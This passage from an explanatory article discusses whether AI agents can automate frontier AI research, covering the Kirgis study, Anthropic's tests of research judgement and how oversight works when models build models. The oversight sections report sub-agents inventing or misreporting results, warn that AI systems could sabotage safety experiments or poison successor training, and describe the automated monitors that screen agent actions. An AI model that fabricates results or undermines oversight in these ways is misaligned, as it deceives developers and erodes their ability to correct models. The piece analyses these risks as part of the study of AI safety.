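If AI reviewers can recognise bad research more reliably than agents can avoid producing it, developers could apply amplification and distillation by using the reviews as a reward in training. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. They would need to include some strong papers to distinguish a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything.

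Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second test on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, reduces the worry that the agent's tools were to blame. Sol tested its ideas on data with real-world changes, while Opus had used almost entirely artificial ones. But Sol used its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team already doubted that runaway self-improvement was near.

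The result is still hard to dismiss because the graders objected mainly to choices that more computing power would not have fixed. Cheap copies of the same agent would probably have made the same choices.

### The disagreement over judgement

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that agents can now write the code and run the experiments, but they disagree about how much the rest of the research work matters.

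Anthropic argues that research judgement may matter less than researchers like to think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that kind of work. Models might also acquire judgement in time, as they have other skills they once lacked.

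Anthropic has some early evidence on whether models can choose the direction of research. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed an unhelpful line of work, showed Claude only what came before, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which acted as judge and could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. But these were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 others, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model would have to do well in both kinds of cases to take over the choice of direction.

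Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement of a known score. If steady improvement is enough, two rejected conference papers are weak evidence about the pace of progress. But if companies need new questions and methods, the work that people still do will become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. The record of architecture search favours a mixed answer. Programs found real improvements within search spaces that people had defined, but the larger gains often came when somebody changed the space.

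Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, it compounds while people still set the direction, or AI systems build their own successors. It considers the first unlikely and thinks current evidence points to the second. Common Dreams quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing a feedback loop in which "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next". Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the present because their estimate falls short of the threshold, but they don't think any of the bottlenecks they examined is certain to hold.

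Several of the people closest to the work want it to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Amodei asked for regulation and a slowdown across the industry. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax", and that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves.

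### Oversight when models build models

Automated building makes faults harder for people to notice, well before any model can produce a full successor. The student picks up the teacher's mistakes from the teacher's answers. In subliminal learning, it can also pick up a preference from data in which nobody can see that preference, at least when the two models share a base model, as a company's successive models and their students often do.

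Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a fault that nobody notices and that every later generation inherits. After ten generations, the chance that the latest model has such a fault is 40%. A separate check that catches four out of five faults lowers this to about 10%. But if the checker learned from the same teacher and misses the same faults, the chance stays close to 40%.

Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. The blog post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could also deliberately sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of later systems. Checking only the finished model might miss this, so developers also need records of which model wrote the data, chose the tests and approved the result.

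In one set-up in the Kirgis study, the main agent handed parts of the job to other agents, which invented or misreported results on five occasions. The main agent caught all five because its instructions required it to verify their work. However, it was looking for errors in plain numbers, which are much easier to find than a hidden preference or a badly chosen experiment.

AI agents also produce more work than people can read. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those were passed to people, so other AI systems determined which transcripts the human reviewers saw.

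Automation may also favour some kinds of research over others. Training loss is easy to measure, and an agent can work on lowering it all night. Scoring whether a model would behave well in an untested situation is much harder. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, or about 12% if only AI-driven research counts. The company calls these estimates conservative, and some safety work needs people more than computers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the research behind the blog post, proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert the work, to see whether oversight is keeping up.

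Restricting the most capable model doesn't necessarily slow work on other models. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so the total hardly changed.
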